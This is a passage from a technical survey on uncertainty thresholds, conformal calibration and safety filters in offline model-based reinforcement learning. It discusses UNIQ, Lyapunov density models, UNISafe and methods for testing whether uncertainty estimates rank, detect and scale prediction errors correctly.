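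On HalfCheetah data that included artificially noisy samples, energy had a correlation of 0.79 with prediction error, so the comparison can work in practice. But the tuned thresholds for the four Walker2d datasets were 5, −5, 5 and −10, so the same energy level meant different things across datasets, even for one robot. On the medium datasets for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, removing the threshold lowered scores by 3 to 14 points, while removing the penalty lowered them by 22 to 38, so most of the protection came from the penalty.

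#### A frozen threshold during model training

Zymla and colleagues use a threshold while training the world model. The model learns by predicting several steps ahead from its own predictions, but early in training these long forecasts are too poor to be useful. After a warm-up phase, they take the median ensemble disagreement at a chosen forecast step, usually the second, over the last ten warm-up iterations. They average this median over at least three training runs and fix the result as the threshold. From then on, a batch of forecasts stops when its mean disagreement reaches the threshold, but never before the fourth step.

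Because disagreement falls as the model improves, the sublevel set of a fixed threshold grows during training, so the same threshold permits longer forecasts later on. The threshold's value also depends heavily on the estimator. The same procedure gave 0.081 for the ensemble, 0.083 for Monte Carlo dropout at a dropout rate of 0.1, and 0.385 for Monte Carlo dropout at a rate of 0.8.

On data from a simulated four-legged robot, the method matched the accuracy of training with fixed 32-step forecasts while using about 72% fewer forecast steps. Zymla and colleagues then replayed the same sequence of forecast lengths without using the disagreement estimate, and the resulting model was just as accurate, so the benefit came from starting with short forecasts and lengthening them. Disagreement was a convenient way to find a good schedule, but this result does not show that it identified which individual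 forecasts were wrong. Zymla and colleagues describe the threshold as an empirical stopping rule, with no guarantee about how often forecasts below it are accurate.

### Switching policies at run time

A threshold on simulated rollouts affects only training data. At run time, it can decide what the agent does in the real environment. Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2025), in *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train two policies separately on the same dataset. One learns by reinforcement learning with ten critics, and the other copies the recorded actions. At each step both propose an action, and the agent takes the reinforcement learner's proposal if

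median Q(s, a_RL) − f · σ(s, a_RL) ≥ median Q(s, a_copy)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the critics. The weight f is larger when the recorded trajectories have similar returns, which Neggatu and colleagues take as a sign of narrow data. Rearranging gives

σ(s, a_RL) ≤ [ median Q(s, a_RL) − median Q(s, a_copy) ] / f

The rule's uncertainty threshold therefore rises with the expected gain. With f = 2, an expected gain of 6 allows a standard deviation of up to 3, while an expected gain of 1 allows only 0.5. As a result, no single sublevel set of σ describes when the agent trusts the learned policy. Because the gain comes from the same critics as σ, an error they share can raise the threshold and lower σ at the same time.

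| Dataset | Copying alone | Reinforcement learning alone | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d expert | 108.2 | 26.7 | 105.4 |
| Hopper expert | 110.6 | 5.3 | 37.8 |
| Small antmaze, diverse data | 87.3 | 0 | 94 |
| Large antmaze, diverse data | 0 | 0 | 49.7 |

The large-maze result is striking because neither policy ever reached the goal alone. On Hopper expert data, however, switching did far worse than copying. Neggatu and colleagues observed that the narrow data made the critics overconfident outside that data, so the agent kept choosing the learned policy when it should have copied. The rule also applies no uncertainty penalty to the copied action, even though the copying policy is also unreliable in states unlike any in the dataset.

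Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025), in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, use a threshold at run time to rule out settings for a safety filter, which adjusts a robot's actions to keep it away from obstacles. Cautious settings slow the robot down, while aggressive ones can leave the filter with no valid action. Their system samples candidate settings, and an ensemble predicts the risk and progress of each. The system discards candidates on which the ensemble members disagree too much, screens the rest for risk, and picks the one with the most predicted progress. They use conformal prediction to set the disagreement threshold from a chosen error rate instead of tuning it by hand.

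### Conformal calibration, step by step

*Conformal calibration* sets a threshold from held-out data without assuming any particular distribution of scores. For an error rate of 5%, the procedure is:

1. Set aside 99 whole trajectories, and don't use them to train the estimator or choose its settings.
2. Give each trajectory a score, such as the highest uncertainty estimate at any of its steps.
3. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
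4. Multiply 0.95 by 99 + 1 and round up, which gives 95.
5. Use the 95th smallest score as the threshold, and accept a new trajectory if its score is no higher.

Suppose a new trajectory comes from the same source as the other 99, so that all 100 are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96 or higher, and the probability of that is 5%. Ties can only make rejection rarer. The argument holds for any estimator, even a poor one.

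Whole trajectories are the safer unit, as when testing a dynamics model, because neighbouring transitions are nearly identical. A 5% error rate requires at least 19 trajectories, because with 18, step 4 would require the 19th smallest score, which does not exist.

The 5% rejection rate is an average over calibration sets. Across sets of 99 trajectories, the true acceptance rate varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. With 999 trajectories, this falls to about 0.7 points. The 5% is also an average over all kinds of familiar trajectory. If one in 20 familiar trajectories took place at night, the threshold could reject all of those and no others and still meet the guarantee.

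The procedure guarantees that new data from the same source will rarely fail the test, but not that unfamiliar data will fail. If the score were a random number unrelated to the trajectory, the threshold would accept 95% of familiar trajectories, as guaranteed, but also 95% of unfamiliar ones. The guarantee also does not cover the trajectories of a newly trained policy, because the held-out trajectories come from the behaviour policy.

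Calibration can also supply the missing scale if the designer computes scores from actual prediction errors. Suppose each held-out trajectory's score is its largest ratio of prediction error to u, and the 95th smallest score is 4. Then, with 95% probability, every error along a new trajectory from the same source is at most 4u, so the error is at most 0.2 where u = 0.05. The factor of 4 may be far too small for a policy that acts differently from the behaviour policy.

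*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) mentions two extensions for data that change. One reweights the held-out scores by how much more often the new source produces such data than the old one. This cannot help with an action that the behaviour policy never took, because the held-out data contain no examples of it. The other extension adjusts the threshold over time to keep the rejection rate near its target. This would be the wrong remedy when the score is the uncertainty estimate itself, because as the policy drifted and more of its trajectories were rejected, the threshold would rise until most of the unfamiliar ones passed.

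### UNIQ and conformal scaling

UNIQ, released in June 2026, uses conformal calibration during offline training. It builds on IQL, which learns state values from recorded actions by fitting an *expectile*, an average that weights high and low values differently depending on a number τ. The expectile is the ordinary mean at τ = 0.5 and approaches the best recorded outcome as τ approaches 1. IQL uses the same τ in every state, while UNIQ lowers τ in states where an ensemble of value functions disagrees.

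UNIQ holds out 20% of the transitions and computes each one's *Bellman residual*, the gap between the ensemble's average value for a state and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. With an error rate of 10%, the conformal procedure gives a number q that about 90% of the residuals do not exceed. UNIQ then divides the disagreement σ(s) by q:

u(s) = σ(s) / q

With a typical setting, τ is about 0.90 when u is 0, exactly 0.70 when u is 1, and about 0.50 when u is 2. So u = 1 acts as a soft threshold between familiar and unfamiliar states.

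Since q is the same for every state, dividing by it doesn't change the ranking of states or the collection of sublevel sets. It only relabels the levels. If q is 2, disagreements of 0.5, 1 and 4 become 0.25, 0.5 and 2, and the level labeled 1 now corresponds to a disagreement of 2. This can be useful because it lets one formula for τ work in tasks whose rewards differ in size.

But the conformal guarantee covers the residuals, and UNIQ applies the threshold to the disagreement. Upadhyay claims in an appendix that u exceeds 1 for at most 10% of familiar states, because both quantities tend to be large in unfamiliar states. This does not follow. Suppose the residuals of the three members' average never exceed 1, and the members value every state at 5 below that average, exactly at it and 5 above it. The disagreement is about 4.1 everywhere, so u is above 4 in every familiar state. If the members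 instead agree on a wrong value in an unfamiliar state, u is zero there. Upadhyay concedes in the main text that q is a scale factor and gives no guarantee for individual states.

UNIQ scored higher than IQL on all nine D4RL locomotion datasets, averaging 85.2 against 81.6, while EDAC averaged 92.9. The evidence that calibration caused the improvement is weak. In a test with one training run per version, the full algorithm scored 59.3 on the Hopper dataset recorded during learning, and the version without calibration (the division by q) scored 16.1. However, only the version without calibration used an extra penalty on disagreement there. With the same penalty, the full algorithm scored 13.7. A version with a single ensemble member, whose disagreement is zero everywhere, averaged 59.1 over four datasets, compared with 59.4 for the full algorithm.

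### How many accepted cases are unfamiliar

A threshold that separates familiar from unfamiliar cases fairly well can still accept many unfamiliar ones if they occur often. Suppose a threshold is conformally calibrated to accept 95% of familiar cases, and it also accepts 40% of unfamiliar ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

| Unfamiliar share of all cases | Familiar cases accepted | Unfamiliar cases accepted | Unfamiliar share of accepted cases |
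|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 855 | 40 | 4.5% |
| 50% | 475 | 200 | 30% |
| 90% | 95 | 360 | 79% |

The estimator and the threshold are the same in every row. If the policy drifts until half of its cases are unfamiliar, the unfamiliar share of accepted cases rises from about 4.5% to about 30%. A designer who tests the threshold only on the behaviour policy's data would not see this, because those data contain few or no unfamiliar cases. The share of cases rejected, which can be measured at run time without labels, is one warning sign. It rises from 10.5% in the first row to 32.5% in the second.

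That warning can fail if the policy is trained against the threshold. In the table, whether an unfamiliar case passes does not affect how often the policy reaches it, but training may favour cases that pass because the policy can collect reward only in those. If half the cases are unfamiliar and all of them pass, unfamiliar cases make up about 51% of those accepted, while the rejection rate is 2.5%, lower than before the policy drifted.

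## Keeping the agent inside the low-uncertainty region

A threshold test checks one state-action pair at a time, so an agent can pass it at every step and still reach a familiar state from which every action leads to an unfamiliar state.

Suppose a robot moves over a floor divided into cells, and its uncertainty estimate depends only on its current cell. The estimate is below the threshold in ten cells. Cells 1 to 6 form a flat block, where the robot can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell. Cells 7 to 10 form a chute that slopes down from cell 6. In the chute, the robot slides one cell further at each step, whatever it does, and from cell 10 it slides onto a floor that does not appear in the logs. The logs contain many slides down the chute, all of which end before the bottom, so the estimate is low in the chute too.

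The robot can stay in the low-uncertainty region indefinitely only from the six cells of the block. A set of states is *control-invariant* if, from every state in it, the agent can choose actions that keep it in the set forever. We can find the largest such set here by deleting every cell from which all actions lead outside the set, then repeating this with the cells that remain. The first pass deletes only cell 10. Cell 9 remains because the robot slides from there to cell 10, which is still in the set during that pass. The next three passes delete cells 9, 8 and 7 in turn, and a fifth deletes nothing.

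Planning ahead helps only if the plan is long enough. A four-step plan that starts in cell 6 and enters the chute ends in cell 10, so it passes the test at every step. A five-step plan would include the exit, but with a longer chute, five steps would also be too few. Kang, Gradu and colleagues prove in *Lyapunov Density Models* (2022) that no fixed planning horizon is enough for every dataset. For any horizon, they construct a dataset on which the agent ends up where every action is almost absent from the data, even though it knows the true dynamics and data density and checks the density at every planned step.

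### Lyapunov density models

The remedy that Kang and colleagues propose is to score each state-action pair by the worst unfamiliarity the agent will meet from there on if it acts as well as it can. Let E(s, a) be the negative logarithm of the data density, which is low where data are plentiful, and suppose that the environment is deterministic. The score is

G(s, a) = min over all later actions of [ max over t ≥ 0 of E(sₜ, aₜ) ]

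This is an example of a *Lyapunov density model*. The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to show that a system can stay near a resting point. A Lyapunov density model is any continuous function G such that G(s, a) is never below E(s, a) and, after any state-action pair, the agent has a next action whose G is no higher.

These properties make every sublevel set of G control-invariant. If G is at most k now, then by the second property there is a next action for which G is also at most k, and the same is true at every later step. If the agent takes these actions, the first property ensures that E never exceeds k, so the density never falls below e⁻ᵏ. When the formula above gives a continuous function, its sublevel sets are the largest with this guarantee.

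The agent can compute G by starting from G = E and repeating a backup that resembles the Bellman update:

G(s, a) ← max{ E(s, a), γ · min over a′ of G(s′, a′) }

This backup takes the larger of the current E and the best next G, so familiar steps cannot offset a very unfamiliar one. A Bellman update instead adds the current reward to the best next value, which lets a good step make up for a bad one.

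Suppose E is 1 in the block, 2 in the chute and 9 on the unrecorded floor, and γ is 1. The first backup raises G from 2 to 9 in cell 10, and the next three do the same in cells 9, 8 and 7, in that order. After a fifth, G is 9 for the step from cell 6 into the chute but still 1 for staying in cell 6. A threshold of 6 on E allows all ten cells, while the same threshold on G allows only the six cells of the block and rules out the step into the chute.

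The backup does not require E to be a density. If E is ensemble disagreement, each sublevel set of G is the part of the corresponding low-disagreement region where the agent can remain.

The behaviour policy that generated the data affects how much of the low-uncertainty region the agent can remain in. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional system that spirals outward when left alone. The agent could remain in only a very small part of the densest region when the data came from random actions centred on zero, but in most of it when the data came from a noisy stabilizing controller.

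### What breaks when density and dynamics are learned

Kang and colleagues train a normalizing flow to estimate the density, a network to represent G, and a policy network to choose the next action in each backup. The next states come from recorded transitions, so training needs no dynamics model. But taking the minimum over next actions favours actions whose G is underestimated, just as the maximum in Q-learning favours actions whose value is overestimated. They therefore add a term adapted from conservative Q-learning to counter underestimates of G for actions outside the data.

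Discounting also weakens the guarantee. With γ = 0.9, the value of 9 on the unrecorded floor falls to 8.1 by cell 10, 6.6 by cell 8 and 5.9 by cell 7. The step from cell 6 into the chute has a value of 5.3, so a threshold of 6 now lets the robot enter the chute and slide to cell 8, where no action is allowed.

Kang and colleagues bound the combined effect of discounting and fitting error. If the density model is exact, an agent that starts with G ≤ −log c has later actions for which

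log P(sₜ, aₜ) ≥ γ⁻ᵗ · [ log c − Rε / (c(1 − γ)) ]

Here P is a probability, ε is the average error in fitting each backup, and R is the largest factor by which the probability can rise along any path. With no fitting error, c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the guaranteed probability falls from 0.01 at the start to about 0.0000034 after 100 steps. With ε = 0.001 and R = 10, the error term subtracts 100 from the logarithm even at the first step, so the guaranteed probability is practically zero. A second version of the bound avoids the discount but assumes that G is almost fully determined after a limited number of steps.

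A learned dynamics model adds another source of error when the agent acts. Kang and colleagues' planner uses such a model to search for short action sequences that keep G below the threshold at every predicted step, then takes the first action and plans again. If the model predicts that the robot will stay in cell 6 but it would actually slip into the chute, the planner looks up G for the wrong cell.

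Kang and colleagues tested the planner on Hopper, a lunar lander and a simulation of blood glucose control. They chose the best threshold for each method by running the controllers in the simulated environments. At those thresholds, the constraint on G earned more reward in every task than constraints on density or ensemble variance. On Hopper, a loose threshold let the robot fall over, and a very strict one made it stand still. The researchers used such failures as a proxy for leaving the data distribution, so the results show better control but do not directly measure how similar the visited states were to the training data.

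### In-distribution barrier functions

A *control barrier function* B is positive inside the region where the agent should stay, and limits how fast the agent may approach the boundary. In its simplest form, it requires

rate of change of B ≥ −k · B

With k = 2, B may fall by at most 1 per second where B is 0.5, and must not fall where B is 0. A safety filter replaces any proposed action that breaks this rule with the closest action that satisfies it.

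Castañeda and co-authors' *in-distribution barrier functions* learn such a region from recordings of safe behaviour alone. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) describes the method. It first trains a policy to copy the recorded actions, then samples random actions in recorded states. If the copying policy gives an action a density below a chosen threshold, the method labels the resulting state as out of distribution. The method then trains B to be positive at recorded states and negative at the labelled ones.

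The labels can be wrong, because an unusual action may lead to a familiar state. A dynamics model must also predict the resulting state, and it is least reliable for actions missing from the data. Tabbara and Sibai don't use these labels. They lower B at the states that a learned model predicts after random actions, whether or not those states are familiar, and rely on other terms in the loss to keep B positive at safe recorded states.

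### How UNISafe works

Unfamiliar situations are not the only ones a robot has to avoid. Seo and colleagues designed their safety filter, UNISafe, to avoid known failures as well. Its world model includes a classifier m(z), trained on labelled recordings, which is positive for safe latent states and negative for failures such as a fallen block. UNISafe adds one number to the latent state z, the uncertainty u of the transition that led there, which it measures by the Jensen-Rényi divergence between ensemble members. The safety margin is then

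ℓ(z, u) = min{ m(z), κ · (ε − u) }

where ε is the uncertainty threshold and κ is a positive scale factor. The margin is negative if the classifier recognizes a failure or if u is above ε. Suppose κ = 1 and ε = 0.5, and the classifier gives a predicted state a comfortable 0.8. If u is 0.2, the margin is 0.3. If u is 0.9, the margin is −0.4, so UNISafe treats the transition as a failure even though the predicted state looks safe. This is how it handles the simulated car that the world model wrongly moved from an unrecorded region to a safe place.

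The safety value V comes from the backup

V(z, u) ← (1 − γ) · ℓ(z, u) + γ · min{ ℓ(z, u), max over a of V(z′, u′) }

Apart from the discounting, this is the Lyapunov density backup with the signs reversed, because high values are now good. A negative V means that, according to the world model, no sequence of actions avoids both known failures and uncertain transitions. Seo and colleagues train V only on simulated rollouts of up to 20 or 30 steps from recorded states. Their final discount factor is 0.9999, so a failure 100 steps away keeps about 99% of its weight.

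The training also produces a *fallback policy*, which chooses the action with the highest V. At run time, another policy or a human operator proposes an action. UNISafe replaces it with the fallback action if the proposed action's uncertainty exceeds ε, or if V at the predicted next state is at or below a small positive limit δ. If the fallback action's uncertainty also exceeds ε, the robot should stop and ask for help.

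Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal calibration on held-out trajectories. They score each trajectory by the 95th percentile of its uncertainty (the 90th in their hardware test). When they used the maximum instead, noise in the ensemble made the threshold so loose that too many unfamiliar transitions passed.

### Results on a simulated car

The car drives at a constant 1 metre per second and can only steer left, steer right or go straight. Its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres. In the first test, the car failed if it strayed more than 0.6 metres from a centre line, and none of the 1,000 recorded trajectories did so. A car on the centre line that points straight at the forbidden region cannot avoid failing, because it needs 0.8 metres to turn away and has only 0.6. The true dynamics are simple enough for Seo and colleagues to compute which states are safe and compare them with the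 states the filter classifies as safe.

In the table below, balanced accuracy is the average of the two columns before it, and guessing would score 0.5. The last column gives the share of runs, each started from a random state, in which the car stayed safe.

| Estimate used for the threshold | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states rejected | Balanced accuracy | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Rényi, calibrated threshold | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
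| Jensen-Rényi, threshold raised by 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.71 | – |
| Jensen-Rényi, threshold lowered by 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.90 | – |
| Variance of the members' means | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Largest predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Density of latent state and action | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Density of latent state alone | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

Raising the threshold by 0.3 made the filter accept more than half of the unsafe states, although that shift is only about 13% of the largest value the divergence can take with ten ensemble members. Lowering it by the same amount did less damage and mostly made the filter reject more safe states. The calibrated threshold was well placed, but conformal calibration does not guarantee the 95% rejection of unsafe states.

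The divergence had only slightly higher balanced accuracy than the variance of the means. The density of state-action pairs was almost as accurate as the variance, but its fallback policy kept the car safe in far fewer runs, so a filter that classifies most states correctly can still have a poor fallback policy.

In the second test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle in the centre. The dataset contained 1,000 expert trajectories that always stayed clear of the obstacle and 50 random ones, some of which hit it. Seo and colleagues compared UNISafe with LatentSafe, the same kind of filter without the uncertainty threshold. LatentSafe wrongly accepted 30% of unsafe states, and UNISafe 5%. From 181 difficult starts, with the car pointing towards the obstacle, 63% of runs stayed safe with LatentSafe and 82% with UNISafe. Over all safe starts, the two filters had similar rates, at 98% and 97%.

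In this test, a car that avoids the obstacle may leave the recorded area. Driving outside that area is safe but unfamiliar, so UNISafe would treat it as a failure. Seo and colleagues switched off the uncertainty penalty there using the car's true position, which a robot with only a camera would not have.

The benefit also depended on how many failures the data contained. With no random trajectories, balanced accuracy was 0.84 for UNISafe and 0.50 for LatentSafe. With 50, it was 0.93 and 0.84. With 500, the recordings covered the hazard well and both methods reached 0.97, so treating uncertain transitions as failures no longer improved accuracy.

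### Pulling blocks from stacks and towers

Seo and colleagues next tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that uses camera images to pull the middle block from a stack of three, so that the top block ends up on the bottom one. The training data were 3,000 trajectories, both successful and failed, and each method ran from 1,000 random starts. The first row of the table has no filter. The next four rows show filters without an uncertainty estimate, though the one trained only on successes treats unfamiliar transitions as failures.

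| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 2% |
| COMBO | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 55% |
| LatentSafe | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7% |
| Trained only on successes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 14% |
| UNISafe, Jensen-Rényi | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 38% |
| UNISafe, variance of the means | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 51% |
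| UNISafe, largest predicted variance | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 39% |
| UNISafe, density | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 28% |

Adding the uncertainty threshold to LatentSafe cut failures from 30% to 20%. Much of this drop came from runs in which the robot neither dropped a block nor completed the task. These unfinished runs rose by seven percentage points, while successes rose by only four. Using the variance of the means instead of the divergence gave slightly fewer failures, though the difference could be due to chance, but left more than a quarter of tasks unfinished.

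Conservative Q-learning and COMBO lower the values of unfamiliar actions during training. Seo and colleagues used both methods to learn the safety value V instead of expected reward. Lowering the values shifts V, so its zero level no longer separates safe states from unsafe ones. They had to choose a new boundary from held-out data, and the filters built with these two methods still failed more often than LatentSafe.

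The pattern was similar with a different policy, trained to imitate 200 safe trajectories. UNISafe reduced its failure rate from 44% to 15%, but unfinished tasks rose from 4% to 28%. With LatentSafe, this policy failed in 51% of runs, more than with no filter.

Seo and colleagues also compared the filter with a reward penalty. They trained a policy offline in a latent world model, subtracting 0.5 times the same divergence from its reward. The policy failed in 63% of runs, and in 95% when the blocks' size, weight and friction varied. When UNISafe filtered the same policy, these rates fell to 26% and 36%. They conclude that a soft penalty is not enough for safety. The experiment supports this for only one penalty weight, and a larger weight might have done better.

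In the hardware test, a robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data contained 720 trajectories, including 90 failures. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse, and let a filter override the actions. The tower collapsed in 8% of replays with UNISafe and 82% with LatentSafe, even though LatentSafe had a larger safety limit (δ = 0.2 instead of 0.05) to make it more cautious. This is strong evidence that UNISafe can interrupt actions that lead to collapse. The test does not measure how often the robot would complete the task, because all the replayed sequences were recorded failures.

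A few further trials changed what the cameras saw. When only the target block had a new colour, uncertainty stayed below the threshold and the filter kept working. When the scene looked very different, even the fallback action was too uncertain, so the robot stopped. These trials illustrate the stopping rule but are too few to estimate how reliably it works.

Seo and colleagues do not claim that UNISafe prevents all failures. Their statistical guarantee covers the uncertainty threshold but not V or the fallback policy, which are learned approximations. They assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and meets no unknown disturbances. They also warn that the world model can be wrong about transitions whose estimated uncertainty is below the threshold, and that the separate ensemble may not capture the world model's uncertainty. Because the backup uses expected outcomes, it does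 not account for the worst outcomes that random variation could produce.

### Planning around known hazards

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, also keeps an agent safe using a world model learned offline, but the safety constraint covers only known hazards and includes no estimate of model uncertainty. A network learns to predict the distance to the nearest hazard, using distances measured by the robot's sensors. If h is the predicted distance minus a chosen buffer, every step of a plan must satisfy

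h(next state) ≥ 0.95 · h(current state)

A robot 0.4 metres outside the buffer may therefore move at most 0.02 metres closer to it in one step. The planner starts from a plan found by random sampling. It then repeatedly replaces the world model and the constraint with linear approximations around the current plan and solves the simpler problem. Younger limits how sharply the networks' outputs can change, which keeps these approximations close to the learned model but does not make the learned model more accurate.

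The constraint also does not guarantee a control-invariant region. The network learns only distance, but the simulated robot has momentum, so a fast-moving robot just outside the buffer may have no action that satisfies the constraint.

Younger tested the planner on two navigation tasks in which touching a hazard ends the episode. In the main comparison, 21% of the planner's episodes ended by touching a hazard, compared with 25% for each of two sampling planners given the same computing time. The difference was not statistically significant. Across all six world models with the same planning horizon, the planners were about equally safe.

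On the task with more obstacles, violations fell from 37% with no buffer to 13% with a buffer of 0.1 or 0.2 metres, but rose to 43% with a buffer of 0.5 metres. At that width, the planner's chosen plan still broke the constraint in 26% of steps, which suggests that there was no valid plan nearby.

For every planner, 93% to 98% of violations came after a plan that broke the constraint in the model. With a buffer of at least 0.1 metres, about 0.04% of plans that met the constraint were followed by a violation within ten steps, compared with 3% of plans that did not. The main problem on these tasks was that the agent had no alternative when no valid plan was available, and Younger suggests adding a fallback controller.

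The warnings were probably this reliable because hazards were common in the data. On the task with more obstacles, only 329 of the 3,442 recorded trajectories ran to full length without a violation. If a hazard were missing from the data, the world model might predict that the robot would jump past it, as Seo and colleagues' model did with the car. The distance network would then measure from the wrong place, and the plan could pass without a warning.

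## Testing the estimate outside the training data

To test an uncertainty estimate where it matters, a designer needs situations that the training data did not cover, along with their true outcomes. Holding out a random part of the dataset supplies outcomes but no new situations, and the held-out data may nearly duplicate the training data. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) describes public code for a robot world model that cuts its recordings into overlapping windows of 40 steps and randomly assigns the windows to training or testing. If a tenth of the windows go into the test set, about 99% of those share 39 of their 40 steps with at least one training window.

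Splitting the dataset by whole trajectory keeps near copies of training transitions out of the test set, but the test data still come from the behaviour policy and contain few of the large errors that the uncertainty estimate should detect and rank. An interval can also be accurate for every kind of action in the dataset but far too narrow for other actions.

### A test procedure

A more informative test has five steps:

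1. Choose test situations that differ from the training data in the way the intended use will. For a reward penalty, these are the state-action pairs that a policy reaches while training in the model. For a safety filter, they are the pairs that the deployed robot will reach, perhaps on a more slippery floor or with a heavier load.
2. Obtain the true outcome of each pair from a simulator, from recordings of a different policy or from trials on the real system.
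3. Compare the estimate with the actual error at several prediction horizons, such as 1, 10 and 100 steps.
4. At each horizon, measure ranking, detection and scale separately.
5. Count independent trajectories, not steps, when judging how certain the results are.

Suppose a model predicts the position of a block after five pushes, all outside the training data.

| Push | Actual error (metres) | Estimated uncertainty (metres) |
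|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.040 |

*Ranking* asks whether larger estimates go with larger errors. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each number by its rank and compares the two lists. If d is the difference between a push's two ranks and n is the number of pushes, then without ties

rank correlation = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

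Only B and C are out of order, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. The correlation is 1 for a perfect ranking and would average 0 for an unrelated estimate.

*Detection* means checking whether the threshold in use separates acceptable errors from unacceptable ones. The true positive rate is the share of unacceptable cases whose estimate is above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable cases above it. If the task tolerates errors up to 0.1 metres, D and E are unacceptable. A threshold of 0.01 detects both with no false positives, but a designer who reads the estimate as a distance and sets the threshold at 0.1 will miss them.

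A test of *scale* checks whether the errors are as large as the estimate implies. If the estimate σ is the standard deviation of a normal distribution, 68.27% of errors should lie within σ and 95.45% within 2σ. The share of errors that actually lie within an interval is its *coverage*. In the example, every error is more than six times its σ, so coverage is zero at both widths, despite the nearly perfect ranking.

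The last step of the procedure matters because the time steps within a trajectory share the same difficulties. If one estimator beats another on each of four independent trajectories, an exact two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 1/8, however many time steps the trajectories contain.

### Transfer and replay in a simulator

Lu and colleagues made the first controlled comparison of ensemble uncertainty measures on the kind of data that model-based training produces. In their *transfer* experiment, they trained an ensemble on one D4RL dataset and tested it on datasets collected using other policies on the same robot.

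In their *replay* experiment, they trained policies in the learned model without any penalty and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They recorded the trajectories of these policies in the model, loaded each state and action into the true simulator, and compared the simulator's next state with the model's prediction. This measures the model's one-step error at the states a policy visits when it exploits the model, and a reward penalty is meant to reflect that error.

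The table gives rank correlations with the squared prediction error, averaged over datasets.

| Measure | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, replay | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
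| Leave-one-out KL divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

On HalfCheetah, the correlation for the ensemble standard deviation fell from 0.82 to 0.61 when the test data came from policies that exploited the model, and the correlations for the next two measures fell by similar amounts. On Hopper, the three correlations hardly changed. Testing on another policy's recordings can therefore overstate how well an estimate ranks the errors that arise during policy training, by an amount that depends on the robot.

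The replay test may be too easy because it uses policies trained without a penalty. Their training did not favor errors that the estimate missed over errors that it caught. A policy trained with the penalty gains most from states where the model is too optimistic and the estimate is low. A designer can check for this by repeating the replay with the final, penalized policy.

The definition of error also affects the result. In the HalfCheetah transfer experiment, the ensemble standard deviation had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the negative log-likelihood of the true next state, compared with 0.82 for squared error. But the likelihood, unlike squared error, depends on the model's predicted variance, which is also part of the ensemble standard deviation, so some of this agreement follows from the definitions.

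Lu and colleagues also tested how well the estimates detect the steps with the largest prediction errors and, in a second test, the steps farthest from any recorded state-action pair. In each test, the steps to be detected were the positives. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random positive has a higher estimate than a random negative, so guessing scores 0.5. Average precision is the share of flagged steps that are positives, averaged over thresholds that catch more and more of the positives. Guessing scores about the share of all steps that are positives. The table shows the results for the ensemble standard deviation, with both robots combined.

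| Share of steps labelled positive | AUC, largest errors | AUC, farthest from data | Average precision, largest errors | Average precision, farthest from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 1% | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

As positives become rarer, the AUC rises but average precision falls. Suppose 100 of 10,000 steps are positives, and a threshold catches 80 of them while raising an alarm on 5% of the other 9,900. That gives 495 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven is correct. Both error rates should therefore be reported at the threshold in use.

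The estimate followed prediction error more closely than distance from the data, and could be low even far from the data. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why training in a learned model works, because a policy can learn from unfamiliar transitions that the model predicts accurately. They also found that errors came in spikes rather than growing steadily as a rollout moved away from the data, and that the model could return to valid states after a spike. An ensemble of this kind is therefore better suited to finding model errors than to enforcing closeness to the data. Because the labels were relative, these scores do not show whether the estimate detects errors above any particular size.

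### Rebuilding a robotic world model

Multiplying every estimate by ten leaves correlations and AUC unchanged, so these metrics cannot test whether the estimates have the right scale. Singh tested the scale on a published system. The *Robotic World Model*, from Li, Krause and Hutter, is a recurrent dynamics model of a four-legged robot. Its follow-up, RWM-U, has an ensemble of five output heads on a shared trunk. It measures the heads' disagreement as the standard deviation of their mean predictions and subtracts this from the reward.

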